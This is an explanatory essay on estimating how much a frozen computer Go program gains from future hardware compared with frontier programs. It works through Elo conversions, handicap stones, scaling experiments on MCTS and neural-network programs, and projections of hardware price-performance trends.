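# Projecting how far today's AI programs will fall behind on future hardware, with computer Go as the case

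## What is being compared, and how strength is measured

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more of the board than the other. Programmers have been writing software to play it since 1968. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) puts programs above human beginners by 1987 and at the level of the best humans only in 2017, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie. Both the programs and their hardware improved over those decades, so match results alone do not show how much of the improvement came from each.

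One way to separate them is to imagine a frozen program, whose code, data and any numbers set in training stay the same while the computer running it gets faster. It may well get stronger for some years, because it can calculate more in the same time. The frontier, meaning the strongest program at each date on that date's hardware, will usually get stronger faster. Projecting how far the frozen program falls behind takes four steps: measuring how much stronger it gets with extra hardware, projecting the hardware, projecting the frontier's strength, and subtracting the frozen program's projected strength from the frontier's. Go suits this exercise because its programs have ratings, and because people made dated forecasts about them that are now old enough to check.

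### Two programs on two machines

Two programs and two machines make four combinations. The ratings in this table are invented, and a higher number means a stronger player.

| | Old hardware | New hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Old program | A: 2000 | B: 2300 |
| New program | C: 2400 | D: 3000 |

Historical records usually include A and D, because each year's best program ran on that year's machines. A projection has to estimate B, the frozen program on the later machine.

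The hardware gain is the step from A to B, here 300 points. The software gap is the step from B to D, here 700 points. They add up to the whole rise of 1000 whatever the numbers are, because B cancels:

(B − A) + (D − B) = D − A

If we instead change the program first, running the new one on the old machine, the step from A to C adds 400 points from software and the step from C to D adds 600 points from hardware. The total is the same, but hardware's share rises from 30% to 60%. The two orders give the same split only if the new program's lead over the old one is the same on both machines, that is, if D − B equals C − A.

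There is little reason to expect the split between hardware and software gains to be the same for every program, because programmers write for the machines they have. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (Christiano, 2021) offered a prize for a chess experiment to separate general improvement from adaptation to bigger computers. In Go, according to *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* (2016), a web page that charts decades of games between programs and humans, extra processor power had little effect between about 2000 and 2006, and then a new search method made it useful again. If the comparison starts with a 2003 program, newer hardware adds little strength and nearly all the later rise counts as software, but if it starts with a 2008 program on a 2003 machine, a good part of the same rise counts as hardware.

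Language models show the same dependence. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compares the computing power needed to train small models of two designs, the older LSTM and the Transformer that displaced it, to the same quality. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much as the Transformer to reach a modest level of quality, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolating to the training budgets of 2017 gives a factor of about 77. These results come from training models rather than running finished programs on faster machines, so they apply to Go only by analogy.

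These are reasons to be cautious about any single figure for hardware's share of progress. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) cites a 2013 survey by Grace of six fields, including game playing, in which gains from better algorithms were roughly 50 to 100% as large as gains from hardware. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson and colleagues, 2022) attributes 49 to 94% of the improvement in a set of fields that includes chess and Go to computing power. Neither range gives the value in cell B for a particular program, and neither does testing a new program on an old machine. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, Hippke (2021) found that the chess program Stockfish 8 fell from about 3,400 rating points to about 3,000 when he cut its computing power to the level of a 1997 home computer. That difference of about 400 points is the step from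 C to D, and a program written in 1997 could have gained more or less than that by running on newer hardware.

### The Elo scale

The physicist Arpad Elo devised the usual scale for chess. It gives each player a number, and the difference between two numbers predicts the result. If D is now the first player's rating minus the second's, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

The expected score is the chance of a win plus half the chance of a draw. Draws are rare or impossible in Go under most rules, so the expected score is simply the chance of winning. Equal ratings give each player 50%. A 400-point lead makes a player ten times as likely to win as to lose. *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, an article in the American Statistical Association's magazine *Chance*, introduces the rule this way.

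Projections mostly need the formula in reverse, because an experiment produces a percentage of games won (p) and the projection needs points:

D = 400 × log10( p / (1 − p) )

A program that wins 63% of its games against an opponent has odds of 0.63/0.37, or 1.70. The base-10 logarithm of that is 0.231, and multiplying it by 400 gives a lead of about 92 points. At 65% the odds are 1.86, the logarithm is 0.269, and the lead is about 108 points.

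Points, unlike win percentages, can be added up. If each of three successive versions beats the one before it 63% of the time, the last is about 277 points above the starting version, and the formula predicts that it will win 83% of their games. That prediction depends on the shape of the curve, which people disagree about. *Elo Win Probability Calculator* (Labelle, 2016) gives an example in which A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time. The formula above gives A a 94.1% chance against C, while a version that uses the normal distribution, apparently Elo's own first choice, gives 95.4%. When both percentages are converted to points with the formula above, they differ by about 45 points after two steps, and a projection may involve ten.

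### Grades and handicap stones

Amateur Go players measure their strength in grades. Beginners start at around 30 kyu and count down to 1 kyu as they improve. The next grade is 1 dan, and the dan grades then rise to 7 dan. Professionals have nine dan grades of their own, and the lowest is nearly equal to amateur 7 dan, according to *Current Frontiers in Computer Go* (Rimmel, Teytaud and colleagues, 2010). Each professional grade spans perhaps a third of an amateur grade.

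A gap in grades can be expressed as the number of handicap stones that would offset it. With a handicap of N, the weaker player takes Black and puts N stones on the board before White's first move. In an even game Black also moves first, but White receives komi, a compensation of around 7.5 points. A handicap of one only removes komi, which is worth about half a move, and each further stone is worth a full move. An N-stone handicap therefore offsets a gap of about N − ½ grades.

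This lets us roughly estimate a program's strength from its games against people. At the end of 1997, three Taiwanese apprentice professionals, each about amateur 6 dan, gave Handtalk, then the leading program, an 11-stone handicap. Handtalk beat two of them and lost to the third. Ten and a half grades below 6 dan is about 6 kyu, so Handtalk was probably near 6 kyu.

Grades are harder to convert to Elo. The European Go Federation's *EGF Official ratings system* sets grades 100 points apart, but these are not Elo points, and the winning chances for a one-grade gap vary with the players' strength. The table gives the federation's older figures and the Elo equivalents calculated with the formula.

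| Weaker player's grade | Chance against a player one grade stronger | Elo per grade |
|---|---|---|
| 20 kyu | 37.8% | about 87 |
| 1 kyu | 27.8% | about 165 |
| 4 dan | 23.6% | about 204 |
| 7 dan | 19.3% | about 248 |

Each grade spans more Elo at higher levels because strong players are more consistent, so the same advantage wins more often. A gain of 500 Elo is nearly six grades among beginners, three around 1 kyu and only two at the top of the amateur scale.

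Even these figures are uncertain. The federation revised its system in April 2021, and a participant in the revision, in the forum thread *New EGF algorithm implemented*, called the original curve "more like a guess", since few game records were available in 1996. The new curve was fitted to recorded games and gives the weaker player better chances around 1 dan, so the table probably overstates how many Elo points a grade is worth there. The revision also moved the grades. The federation's announcement, in the thread *EGF Rating System Commission Report 2020*, mentions a 1 kyu player whose new rating was high enough to play as 1 dan.

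Other estimates vary widely. Labelle collected values from about 50 Elo per stone on one Asian server to 302 for professionals, a figure based on what he calls a bold extrapolation from komi statistics. The American Go Association uses a constant of about 270, which Labelle thinks is clearly too high for weak players.

Large handicaps are also hard to convert into grades. *Rating System Math*, from the Go server KGS, subtracts one rank for every stone but warns that the relationship is probably not linear beyond a few stones. The Australian Go Association's *AGAGoR Ratings Overview* leaves out games with more than six. In 1998 Martin Müller beat The Many Faces of Go, one of the best programs of the day, after giving it 29 stones, but this doesn't show a difference of exactly 28½ grades. It is safer to keep a measurement in its original unit and convert only at the end, using the rate for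 the players' level and giving a range.

### Three kinds of Go program

How a faster machine affects a frozen program depends on where the program uses computing power, and Go programs have used it in three different ways.

Until 2006 the leading programs, such as GNU Go and The Many Faces of Go, ran on hand-written rules. Broadly, such a program sorts the stones into groups, judges which groups are safe, reads out local fights a few moves deep, collects suggestions from its various routines, and plays the one with the highest value. It involves essentially no training. The computing happens at each move, and the rules can use only a limited amount of it, so a machine twice as fast mostly finishes the same routine in half the time and picks the same move.

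Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) replaced much of that judgment with simulation. The program keeps a tree of possible continuations in memory and repeats a cycle of four steps for as long as it has time:

1. Starting from the current position, it walks down the tree, choosing at each point the move with the best score.
2. On leaving the tree it plays the rest of the game out to the end with partly random moves. This is a playout.
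3. It records the win or loss at every position it passed through.
4. It adds one new position to the tree.

The score in the first step balances two aims. In the classical version that Rimmel and colleagues describe, it is

W/n + C × √(log N / n)

where n is the number of simulations that have tried the move, W is how many of them ended in a win, N is the number of simulations through the position, and C is a constant. The first term favours moves that have done well and the second favours moves that few simulations have tried. When time runs out, the program typically plays the move it has simulated most.

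Here nearly all the computing power goes into choosing the current move, and a faster machine can run more playouts. Preparation takes comparatively little computing. It relies on patterns from professional games and a lot of tedious tuning by hand. Making the playouts play better on their own can make the whole program weaker, because it matters most that they are balanced between Black and White. In a race between two groups to capture each other, the playouts may give each side about a 50% chance when one side has clearly won. More playouts of the same kind will tend to repeat that error.

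AlphaGo and its successors keep the tree but guide it with neural networks. A neural network is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the outputs are useful. For a given position, one output ranks the moves worth examining and another estimates who is winning. The first AlphaGo combined that estimate with playouts, and later versions dropped the playouts. These programs use computing power both in training, often over millions of games the program plays against itself, and at every move of a real game.

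The division matters a great deal for a frozen program because new hardware lets it search more positions per move but leaves its weights unchanged. Retraining it on a bigger machine would produce different weights, and so a different program. A commenter on Christiano's post reports that KataGo, an open-source program of this type, holds a rank of 5 dan on the Online Go Server while running on a single processor core with one playout per move. For KataGo, one playout means roughly one network evaluation and no real search. The commenter adds that older programs could not reach that rank on large computing clusters. The commenter gives no data, but if the report is even roughly right, most of KataGo's strength is already in its weights before a game begins.

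### What to fix before projecting

A projection needs four decisions in advance, and careless ones can move the answer by more than the measurement error.

The first decision is what stays frozen. Code, data and weights are frozen by definition. But many programs also carry an opening book, a store of prepared moves, and if someone compiled it on a large computer, the program benefits from computing power that the old machine never had. The rules must also cover memory and processors. On a sixteen-core machine, a program written for one core gains nothing from the other fifteen until somebody rewrites it, and then it is no longer frozen.

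Time per move should stay the same throughout the comparison. For a searching program, doubling the time per move has much the same effect as doubling the machine's speed, so a comparison that increases both counts the improvement twice.

The comparison also depends on the size or price of the machine. *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* plots a November 2014 event that used two-core laptops on the same chart as AlphaGo's October 2015 match, which used 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips. Very little of that difference comes from faster chips, because DeepMind used far more of them. It is fair to run the frozen program either on a new machine of the same price or on whatever machine the frontier program has. Leaving the old program on a laptop while giving the new one a data centre would be unfair, because it would count the difference in spending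 as part of the software gap.

Finally, measured strength depends on the opponents. Ratings are comparable only among players who have met, directly or through other players. Testing a program mainly against versions of itself tends to exaggerate its improvement, so games against an unrelated third program are a useful check. Rating lists can also include results from different hardware. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Hippke (2021) found that a large chess list that uses a fast modern processor as its standard gave the 1997 program Fritz 5.32 a rating earned on a Pentium 90. That rating belongs in cell A but could easily be copied into cell B by mistake.

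## Measuring what more hardware buys a Go program that does not change

An experimenter can estimate how an old Go program will play on future hardware by giving it more time per move, which can stand in for a faster computer. The program plays matches at 1, 2, 4 and 8 times some base effort, and the results show how much strength each doubling adds. Go programmers have done this many times since 2008. Extra computing power usually helped a great deal, but each doubling tended to help less than the one before, and a projection depends heavily on how quickly those gains shrink.

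### From match results to a curve

The procedure is simple, though it takes a lot of computer time:

1. Choose a base effort, such as 1,000 playouts per move, or five seconds per move on a particular computer.
2. Set up versions of the program that differ only in effort, each with twice as much as the last.
3. Play every version against opponents of roughly its own strength, for hundreds of games or more.
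4. Convert the percentages of games won to Elo.
5. Plot the ratings against the number of doublings and fit a curve.

Measuring effort in playouts makes the result independent of the computer, while measuring it in seconds is closer to a real game. Some programs count visits instead. A participant in the forum thread *KataGo V1.3* explains that a program can keep part of its search tree from the previous move. Visits include these earlier simulations as well as new playouts, so a limit of 1,000 visits usually means fewer than 1,000 new simulations.

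Estimating an Elo difference precisely takes many games. When two versions are evenly matched, 100 games leave a margin of error of about 70 Elo either way, 500 games about 30, and 5,000 games about 10. Lopsided matches give less precise estimates. Near an even score, one extra percentage point of wins adds about 7 Elo to the estimated difference, but at 95% it adds about 40, so a little luck can shift the estimate a lot.

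The simplest curve is a straight line, in which every doubling adds the same number of points, a:

rating after n doublings = starting rating + a × n

A flattening curve lets each doubling add only a fraction, r, of what the previous one added:

rating after n doublings = starting rating + a × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

The table compares them assuming the first doubling adds 100 Elo. In the flattening version, the gain per doubling halves every five doublings, so r is about 0.87.

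| Doublings | Straight line | Flattening curve | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 300 | 263 | 37 |
| 5 | 500 | 386 | 114 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 579 | 421 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 724 | 1,276 |

After three doublings the curves are 37 points apart, about the margin of error of a 300-game match, so a short experiment can't distinguish them. After ten they are 421 points apart, enough for the stronger player to win about 92% of games. This flattening curve never rises more than about 770 points above the start, however fast the machine gets. Other flattening curves have no ceiling, and a few measurements will rarely show which kind a program follows.

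Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, one of the strongest Go programs of the time, did not trust a straight-line extrapolation. Replying to Laskos in *Go questions*, a forum thread from before AlphaGo, he expected that Crazy Stone would still lose to professionals if it ran a million times faster, and that progress would need better algorithms. Extending his own figures in a straight line gives the opposite result. He estimated that each doubling of speed added about 100 Elo on the full board against other programs, and that the top programs were about five stones, or more than 1,000 Elo, behind professionals. A million-fold speedup is about 20 doublings, which at 100 Elo each would add 2,000 points, more than enough to close that gap.

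### Falling returns in programs that use playouts

In 2008 the programmer Don Dailey ran a large study of two MCTS programs on the small 9 by 9 board, where games finish sooner. MoGo was one of the best programs of the day and FatMan was much weaker. Dailey started MoGo at 64 playouts per move and FatMan at 1,024, which made them about equally strong, and then repeatedly doubled both numbers. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace 2013) reports a gain of around 100 Elo per doubling, shrinking as the doublings continued. Around the middle of the range, a program won roughly 65% of games against a copy of itself with half the computing power.

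An average like this doesn't show how steeply the gain from each doubling falls. MoGo's rating rose by 405 points when it went from 64 playouts to 128, but by only 123 when it went from 16,384 to 32,768. At 64 playouts the program has barely looked at most of its legal moves, so almost any extra search rules out some terrible ones.

MoGo's developers also tested the program on the full 19 by 19 board. In *Scalability and Parallelization of Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Bourki, Chaslot and colleagues (2010) played MoGo against a copy of itself that ran half as many simulations per move. The Elo figures below are converted from their win percentages.

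| Simulations per move | Wins on 9 by 9 | Elo | Wins on 19 by 19 | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 against 1,000 | 71.1% | 156 | 90.5% | 392 |
| 8,000 against 4,000 | 68.7% | 137 | 84.5% | 295 |
| 32,000 against 16,000 | 66.5% | 119 | 80.2% | 243 |
| 512,000 against 256,000 | 61.0% | 78 | 58.5% | 60 |

On the full board, the gain from doubling the number of simulations fell from nearly 400 Elo to about 60 as the number grew. The last figure has a margin of error of about 12 points, far too small to explain the drop. Bourki and colleagues point out that researchers usually publish tests with few simulations, because long games take a lot of computation, while programs in serious games run many more, so extrapolating from the published tests is risky. A straight line drawn from the first doubling alone would predict a gain of about 3,500 Elo between 1,000 and 512,000 simulations. Interpolating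 between the measured values gives about 2,050.

Baudiš and Gailly (2012), in *PACHI*, ran perhaps the most careful experiment of this period. They tested their own open-source program, Pachi, on the full board against Fuego, an unrelated MCTS program from the University of Alberta. They fixed Fuego at 550,000 playouts per move and varied Pachi from 15,625 to 8 million, which is nine doublings, with 5,000 games at each setting. Because Pachi was stronger at the higher settings, they made it give Fuego a large head start in points. They repeated the series with a different head start and got a curve of nearly the same shape.

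Pachi gained about 100 Elo per doubling in the middle of the range, where the two programs used equal time, and about 50 at the top, with no sign of a plateau. At 8 million playouts, Pachi took up to two minutes per move and some games lasted over nine hours, so the experiment could not go further.

The middle of Pachi's range was near 250,000 playouts, where MoGo was gaining only about 60 Elo per doubling against a copy of itself. Gains can evidently level off at different points for programs of the same general type, so it is better to measure the program being projected than to use a similar program's curve.

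Differences in scaling can even change which program is stronger. With Pachi at about 5,000 playouts per move, Fuego was 110 Elo ahead. With Pachi at 20,000, they were about even. At 250,000, with equal thinking time, Pachi was three stones stronger, though neither program had changed. If Pachi were the new program and Fuego the old one, a test would show substantial software progress on a fast machine but none on a slow one.

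### Why matches against a copy overstate the gain

Many of these experiments test a program against a weaker version of itself. Such an opponent is always available and close in strength, but using it inflates the measured gain.

Two copies of a program use the same playouts, so if those playouts misjudge a certain kind of fight, both copies misjudge it and neither can reliably exploit the other's mistake. The copies differ only in how much they search, and the one that searches more has an advantage in nearly every position where they disagree. An unrelated opponent may play that kind of fight correctly and beat the program in games that extra search would not have saved.

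Baudiš and Gailly compared how much Pachi gained from extra hardware in self-play and against another program, Fuego. Going from one processor core to two made Pachi 380 Elo stronger against its own slower copy but only 150 stronger against Fuego. A cluster of 128 machines was 340 Elo stronger than a cluster of two when they played each other, and 200 stronger when both played Fuego. In their conference slides, *Pachi* (2011), they asked other researchers to avoid self-play experiments altogether.

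Dailey investigated the same problem after Coulom raised it. Dailey's original ratings came from a pool of many levels of MoGo and FatMan, plus the hand-written program GNU Go. He then re-rated the first ten levels of MoGo using only games against GNU Go, up to 500 per level. McIntyre (2008), in *Is Rémi correct?*, forwarded the results to GNU Go's developers. Both columns fix GNU Go's rating at 1,800.

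| MoGo's playouts per move | Rating from the mixed pool | Rating from GNU Go games only |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 688 | 1,004 |
| 256 | 1,331 | 1,534 |
| 1,024 | 1,751 | 1,814 |
| 4,096 | 2,058 | 2,016 |
| 32,768 | 2,470 | 2,319 |

Over nine doublings, MoGo gained 1,782 points in the pool (about 198 per doubling) but 1,315 against GNU Go (about 146 per doubling). The comparison isn't perfect, since Dailey used a slightly different setting of GNU Go in the new test. The ratings at both ends are also uncertain, because MoGo won about 1% of its games at one end and about 95% at the other. Still, the gap appeared at several levels in a row, and Dailey accepted that it was real.

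A mixed pool normally reduces the exaggeration because rating software finds the ratings that best fit all the results at once. Suppose a version beats its predecessor 80% of the time but does no better than the predecessor against three unrelated programs. The match between the two versions suggests a gap of about 240 points and the other games suggest no gap, so the fitted gap falls somewhere between, depending on how many games of each kind there are. Dailey's pool still overstated the gain relative to GNU Go because so many of its members were versions of the same two MCTS programs. A better pool omits or limits games between versions of the program under test and includes several unrelated opponents at each level of strength.

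When only self-play results exist, the right correction is uncertain, but multiplying the gain by something between 0.4 and 0.75 is reasonable. Pachi's gains against Fuego were about 40% of its self-play gains in one test and about 60% in the other. MoGo's gain against GNU Go was 74% of its gain in the pool. Coulom's rule of thumb was that an improvement of N Elo against another Monte Carlo program is worth about N/2 against GNU Go, and maybe less against people. These cases are few, and the factor probably varies with the opponent.

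Gains against human players seem to be smaller still. Coulom reported that a new version of Crazy Stone would sometimes improve by 100 points against programs but show almost no improvement on the KGS server. Pachi held a rank of 1 dan on KGS with eight threads, the parallel streams of work into which a program divides its search, and 3 dan on 64 machines with 22 threads each. It gained two grades from 176 times as many threads, or about seven and a half doublings, which is roughly a quarter of a grade per doubling. That is far less than the self-play results would suggest, although some of the shortfall comes from the difficulty of coordinating 64 machines.

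The number of stones an Elo gain is worth also depends on the opponent. Baudiš and Gailly found that one handicap stone was worth about 70 Elo to Pachi against Fuego, so a doubling worth 100 Elo came to nearly one and a half stones. According to Coulom, one stone was worth about 230 Elo among KGS players around 5 dan, so the same 100 Elo would be less than half a stone. Using Fuego's rate to predict results against strong humans would overstate the gain about threefold.

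### Programs with neural networks

Neural networks guide a Go program's search better than earlier methods did. This could make extra search less valuable, because the program can already pick out good moves with little search, or more valuable, because each simulation is more reliable. The evidence suggests that extra search still made programs stronger.

In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) rated AlphaGo on different hardware by running a tournament between its configurations, with two seconds per move. The first four rows below are single machines and the rest are clusters. The graphics chips evaluate positions with the networks, while the ordinary processors handle the search and the playouts.

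| Graphics chips | Processors | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 2,181 |
| 2 | 48 | 2,738 |
| 4 | 48 | 2,850 |
| 8 | 48 | 2,890 |
| 64 | 428 | 2,937 |
| 112 | 764 | 3,079 |
| 176 | 1,202 | 3,140 |
| 280 | 1,920 | 3,168 |

Going from one graphics chip to two added 557 points, from two to four added 112, and from four to eight added only 40. The number of processors stayed at 48 throughout, so this is not a normal scaling curve. With one chip, the search was probably spending much of its time waiting for the networks. Once that bottleneck was gone, more chips added little without more processors to keep them busy.

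The step from the best single machine to the largest cluster is closer to a true increase in hardware. On the cluster, AlphaGo had 35 times as many graphics chips and 40 times as many processors, a little over five doublings, and gained 278 Elo points. That is about 54 points per doubling in games between versions of the same program, and the gain against unrelated opponents may have been lower. A single machine 35 times as fast would probably have gained more, because the cluster had to coordinate its machines over a network.

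A small test of a commercial program gives higher figures. In the forum post *The scaling of Deep Learning MCTS Go engines*, Laskos matched Crazy Stone Deep Learning, a later version that used a neural network, against itself, giving one side ten seconds per move and the other five. He ran 80 games on a phone, where he judged the program to be about 3 dan, and 80 on a PC ten to twelve times as fast, where he judged it to be about 6 dan. The side with more time won 58 games on the phone and 56 on the PC, for gains of 168 and 147 Elo.

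The two gains do not differ meaningfully, because with 80 games the phone result is compatible with anything from about 90 to 270 Elo. Their average is more informative. Laskos also converted the gains into grades on the European federation's scale and got 0.87 of a grade per doubling on the phone and 0.63 on the PC. As a check, his own estimates of the program's level put it about three grades higher on the PC, which was 3.3 to 3.6 doublings faster than the phone, so the gain was 0.84 to 0.90 of a grade per doubling. The agreement is encouraging, though both level estimates are rough. Laskos thought the gain might shrink to 0.3 of a stone for a program at high professional level, because a stone spans more Elo there.

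The most recent measurements are for KataGo. *Modeling Elo Ratings for KataGo 18b and 28b Networks* (2024) describes an experiment that pitted two KataGo networks against each other on a MacBook. The 18b network was the established one and the 28b was a larger network still in development. The experiment ran for 120 rounds, each with eight new pairings of search limits, and a procedure increasingly favoured pairings that looked evenly matched. The author then fitted this model to the results:

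log-odds that 28b wins = 0.344 − 1.500 × ln(visits for 18b) + 1.553 × ln(visits for 28b)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the log-odds are ln(chance of winning / chance of losing). The Elo gain from a doubling is the network's coefficient times ln 2, times 400/ln 10 to convert log-odds to Elo, or about 120 times the coefficient. Doubling the visits adds about 181 Elo for the 18b network and 187 for the 28b.

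Those are large gains for a program whose network already plays so well, but there are reasons to discount them. Both sides are versions of KataGo, so the self-play problem applies. If the correction factor of 0.4 to 0.75 from the older programs carries over, which nobody has shown, the gain against unrelated opponents would be 70 to 140 Elo per doubling. The searches were also small. The published table of evenly matched settings runs from 4 to 512 visits for the 18b network, and 512 visits took about five seconds on the laptop with one search thread. Finally, the model assumes that every doubling adds the same Elo, so it cannot show whether the gains shrink as the search grows. Extrapolating to tens of thousands of visits would repeat the mistake of judging MoGo from its first few doublings.

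The same experiment shows why a projection should track seconds as well as visits. The 28b network was stronger with equal visits, but each of its visits took about one and a half times as long, and the two networks were nearly level when given equal time on a single thread.

### Faster processors and more processors

The discussion so far treats every doubling of computing power the same, whatever its source. Doubling a processor's speed helps a search program almost automatically, but doubling the number of processors may help less because a tree search is hard to divide. The program uses the results of earlier simulations to decide where to run the next ones, and when it runs several at once, it can't use the results of one to direct the others.

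Good programs lost little efficiency when they ran on multiple cores of one machine. Pachi played as well on 22 cores as it did on one core with 21.7 times as long, which is within the margin of error of perfect scaling. Coulom found that Crazy Stone scaled almost linearly up to 24 cores. Pachi scaled much worse across machines connected by an ordinary network. Going from 2 machines to 64 added 160 Elo, or 200 after Baudiš and Gailly added a method that steered different machines towards different parts of the search tree. Each doubling of machines therefore added 32 to 40 Elo, while doubling the playouts on a single machine added 50 to 100.

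MoGo gained more from extra machines on the full board than on the small one. Bourki and colleagues found that MoGo running on 32 machines beat MoGo running on 16 in about 63% of full-board games, but in only 52% of games on the small board. They equate the full-board result with a true doubling in speed, though its margin of error is more than five percentage points.

A fair test of a "frozen" program should probably allow the number of search threads to change, since that alters a setting and leaves the code and weights alone. In the KataGo experiment, the 18b network handled 3.8 times as many visits per second on the same laptop with 16 threads as with one, and the 28b network handled 2.5 times as many with 12. But searching in parallel loses some strength. A formula in KataGo's documentation puts the loss at 112 Elo for 16 threads at a base of 800 visits, though the formula is old and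 may not suit the newer networks. A projection that counts visits per second and ignores this loss will overstate the hardware gain.

### When more hardware buys little

The older hand-written programs may gain almost nothing from more hardware. Another participant in the *Go questions* thread asked whether any game was so hard for computers that a doubling gave no more than 10 Elo. Joona Kiiski, a chess programmer, replied that Go had been such a game until Monte Carlo techniques arrived. His reply is a recollection, not an experimental result, but it is consistent with programs that mostly just finish sooner on a faster machine.

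GNU Go had a level setting that made it compute more, but raising it didn't reliably improve play. Weston Markham, replying to Dailey, recalled that slightly older versions played best at level 8, a little worse at level 9 and worse again at level 10. Above level 10, play seemed to improve but took dramatically longer. In Dailey's own games, MoGo with 128 playouts won 5% of games against GNU Go at level 10 and 3% against level 8, which also suggests that level 8 was stronger, though the difference is small and based on few wins.

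A program that combined rules with simulation could also play worse with more computing power. The Many Faces of Go had added Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) to its store of Go knowledge by 2008, and that November it won both divisions of an online tournament on a 32-core system. *Forty-fourth KGS Computer Go Tournament* (2008) reports that it played worse on more than 32 cores. David Fotland, who wrote the program, thought even 32 might be too many, because with so many playouts "the Many Faces knowledge is less effective". By contrast, MoGo, an MCTS program from the same year that relied more purely on simulation, had achieved its best results on an 800-node system.

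Even programs that scale well overall hardly improve with more search on certain positions. In *Investigating the Limits of Monte Carlo Tree Search Methods in Computer Go*, Huang and Müller tested ten leading programs of 2012 and 2013 on two kinds of position on the small board. They ran nine MCTS programs with 1,000 to 128,000 playouts, and the tenth program was GNU Go.

One set contained 33 positions involving seki, a standoff in which neither player can attack without losing their own stones, so both groups survive. Random playouts tend to miss this because one side blunders into the standoff and loses its group. Zen and Steenvreter, whose playouts contained a lot of Go knowledge, solved all 33 at their best settings. Fuego, whose playouts had no knowledge of seki, failed about half. Increasing the number of playouts from 1,000 to 128,000, or seven doublings, helped most programs only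 slightly. The exception was Aya, which improved from 27 correct answers to 32. GNU Go, which did not use playout-based search, solved 29.

The other set had 15 positions in which White is winning because it has two groups that any competent player would keep alive. In a playout, either group may die by accident. If each survives 60% of the time, both survive in only 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of playouts, and a program playing Black will estimate that it is ahead. Huang and Müller tested whether each program's estimate of Black's chances fell to 30% or below. Fuego's stayed above 30% in every position, even with 128,000 playouts. When Huang and Müller added a few stones to make one of the groups completely secure, search could often settle the remaining fight. Two separate fights produce too many combinations of moves for the tree to cover, so the program relies on its playouts, which misjudge the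 position.

Extra search can even make some decisions worse. Bourki and colleagues gave MoGo a position with a capturing race it had already won, so any further move there was wasted. MoGo correctly played elsewhere every time with 1,000 simulations, but only 58% of the time with 30,000. They also added a solver for such races, which helped in some test positions, but MoGo with the solver never won more than half its games against the unmodified version.

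These blind spots can cap a frozen program's rating. Suppose an opponent can steer one game in ten into a fight that the program always misjudges. The program then can't win more than 90% of the games on any hardware, so its rating against that opponent can't be more than about 380 points above the opponent's. Bourki and colleagues cite an experiment by Hideki Kato in which an MCTS program reached a plateau against GNU Go as the number of simulations grew. Pachi showed no such plateau against Fuego, but Fuego was also an MCTS program and had many of the same weaknesses. A frontier program with better judgment might expose those weaknesses much more often, and an old program's measured gains against its contemporaries would then overstate how well it could keep up.

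## Projecting the hardware and the frontier, and combining them

The experiments above measure how much a frozen program gains per doubling of computing power. To forecast how far it will fall behind by a given year, we also need to know how many doublings new hardware will bring by then and how strong the best program will be. We can estimate both from past trends, but those trends often combine factors that a projection has to separate.

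### Three meanings of "future hardware"

"A computer of ten years from now" can mean one that will sell for the same price as today's, the best machine of the same class (for example, the fastest single graphics chip on sale), or the largest machine anyone will use to run this kind of program.

For a fixed price, the relevant trend is the computing power that a dollar buys. Epoch AI, an AI research institute, estimates that for AI chips this grew by 49% a year (90% interval 36 to 66%) between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025, after inflation. That is a doubling every 1.7 years. Performance per dollar grew only about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The 49% estimate averages over the chips bought in each quarter, so it reflects buyers' choices as well as the technology.

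Longer records show slower growth. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues fitted trends to Nvidia's data-centre graphics chips from 2007 to 2025 in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026). Performance per dollar grew by 40.8% a year for calculations with 16-bit numbers and 31.3% with 32-bit numbers, which are more precise but slower to process. An earlier study by Epoch AI found that performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years for graphics chips in general and every 2.07 years for those used in machine learning, or about 33% and 40% a year. For a projection of ten years or more, 30 to 40% seems safer than 49%, which comes from only twelve quarters of data and depends heavily on one new generation of chips.

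The best machine of a given class improves faster, partly because it gets more expensive. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the top Nvidia chip of each year gained 68.7% a year in 16-bit performance while its launch price rose 22.7% a year. At that rate, the price rises nearly eightfold in a decade.

The size of the largest machine depends mostly on how much someone is willing to pay for it. Thompson and colleagues found that the computing power behind Go programs grew by about 95% a year from 1990. The cost of the hardware peaked in 2008, when MoGo's developers used supercomputers, and again in 2016 with AlphaGo. In chess, the cost peaked in 1996 and 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue played the world champion Garry Kasparov, and then fell. A trend toward larger machines can evidently reverse once people lose interest in paying for them.

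| Meaning of "future hardware" | Trend | Growth per year | Doublings in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same price | Nvidia data-centre chips, 32-bit, 2007–2025 | 31% | 3.9 |
| Same price | Nvidia data-centre chips, 16-bit, 2007–2025 | 41% | 4.9 |
| Same price | AI chips bought in 2023–2025 | 49% | 5.8 |
| Same class | Best Nvidia chip of each year, 16-bit | 69% | 7.5 |
| Largest machine | Go programs since 1990 | 95% | 9.6 |

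A ten-year projection can therefore contain more than twice as many doublings under one definition as under another. Even the same-price rows leave out some costs. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) says its version of this trend covers only the purchase price, not electricity, cooling or infrastructure.

### Doublings that an old program cannot use

These chip trends all describe peak performance on a specification sheet. A frozen program may get much less, because chip makers have added computing power in forms that older programs weren't written to use.

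Extra cores help less than faster ones, even when a program can use them. Grace quotes a rule of thumb from chess forums that doubling a processor's speed is worth 60 Elo and doubling the number of processors is worth 40.

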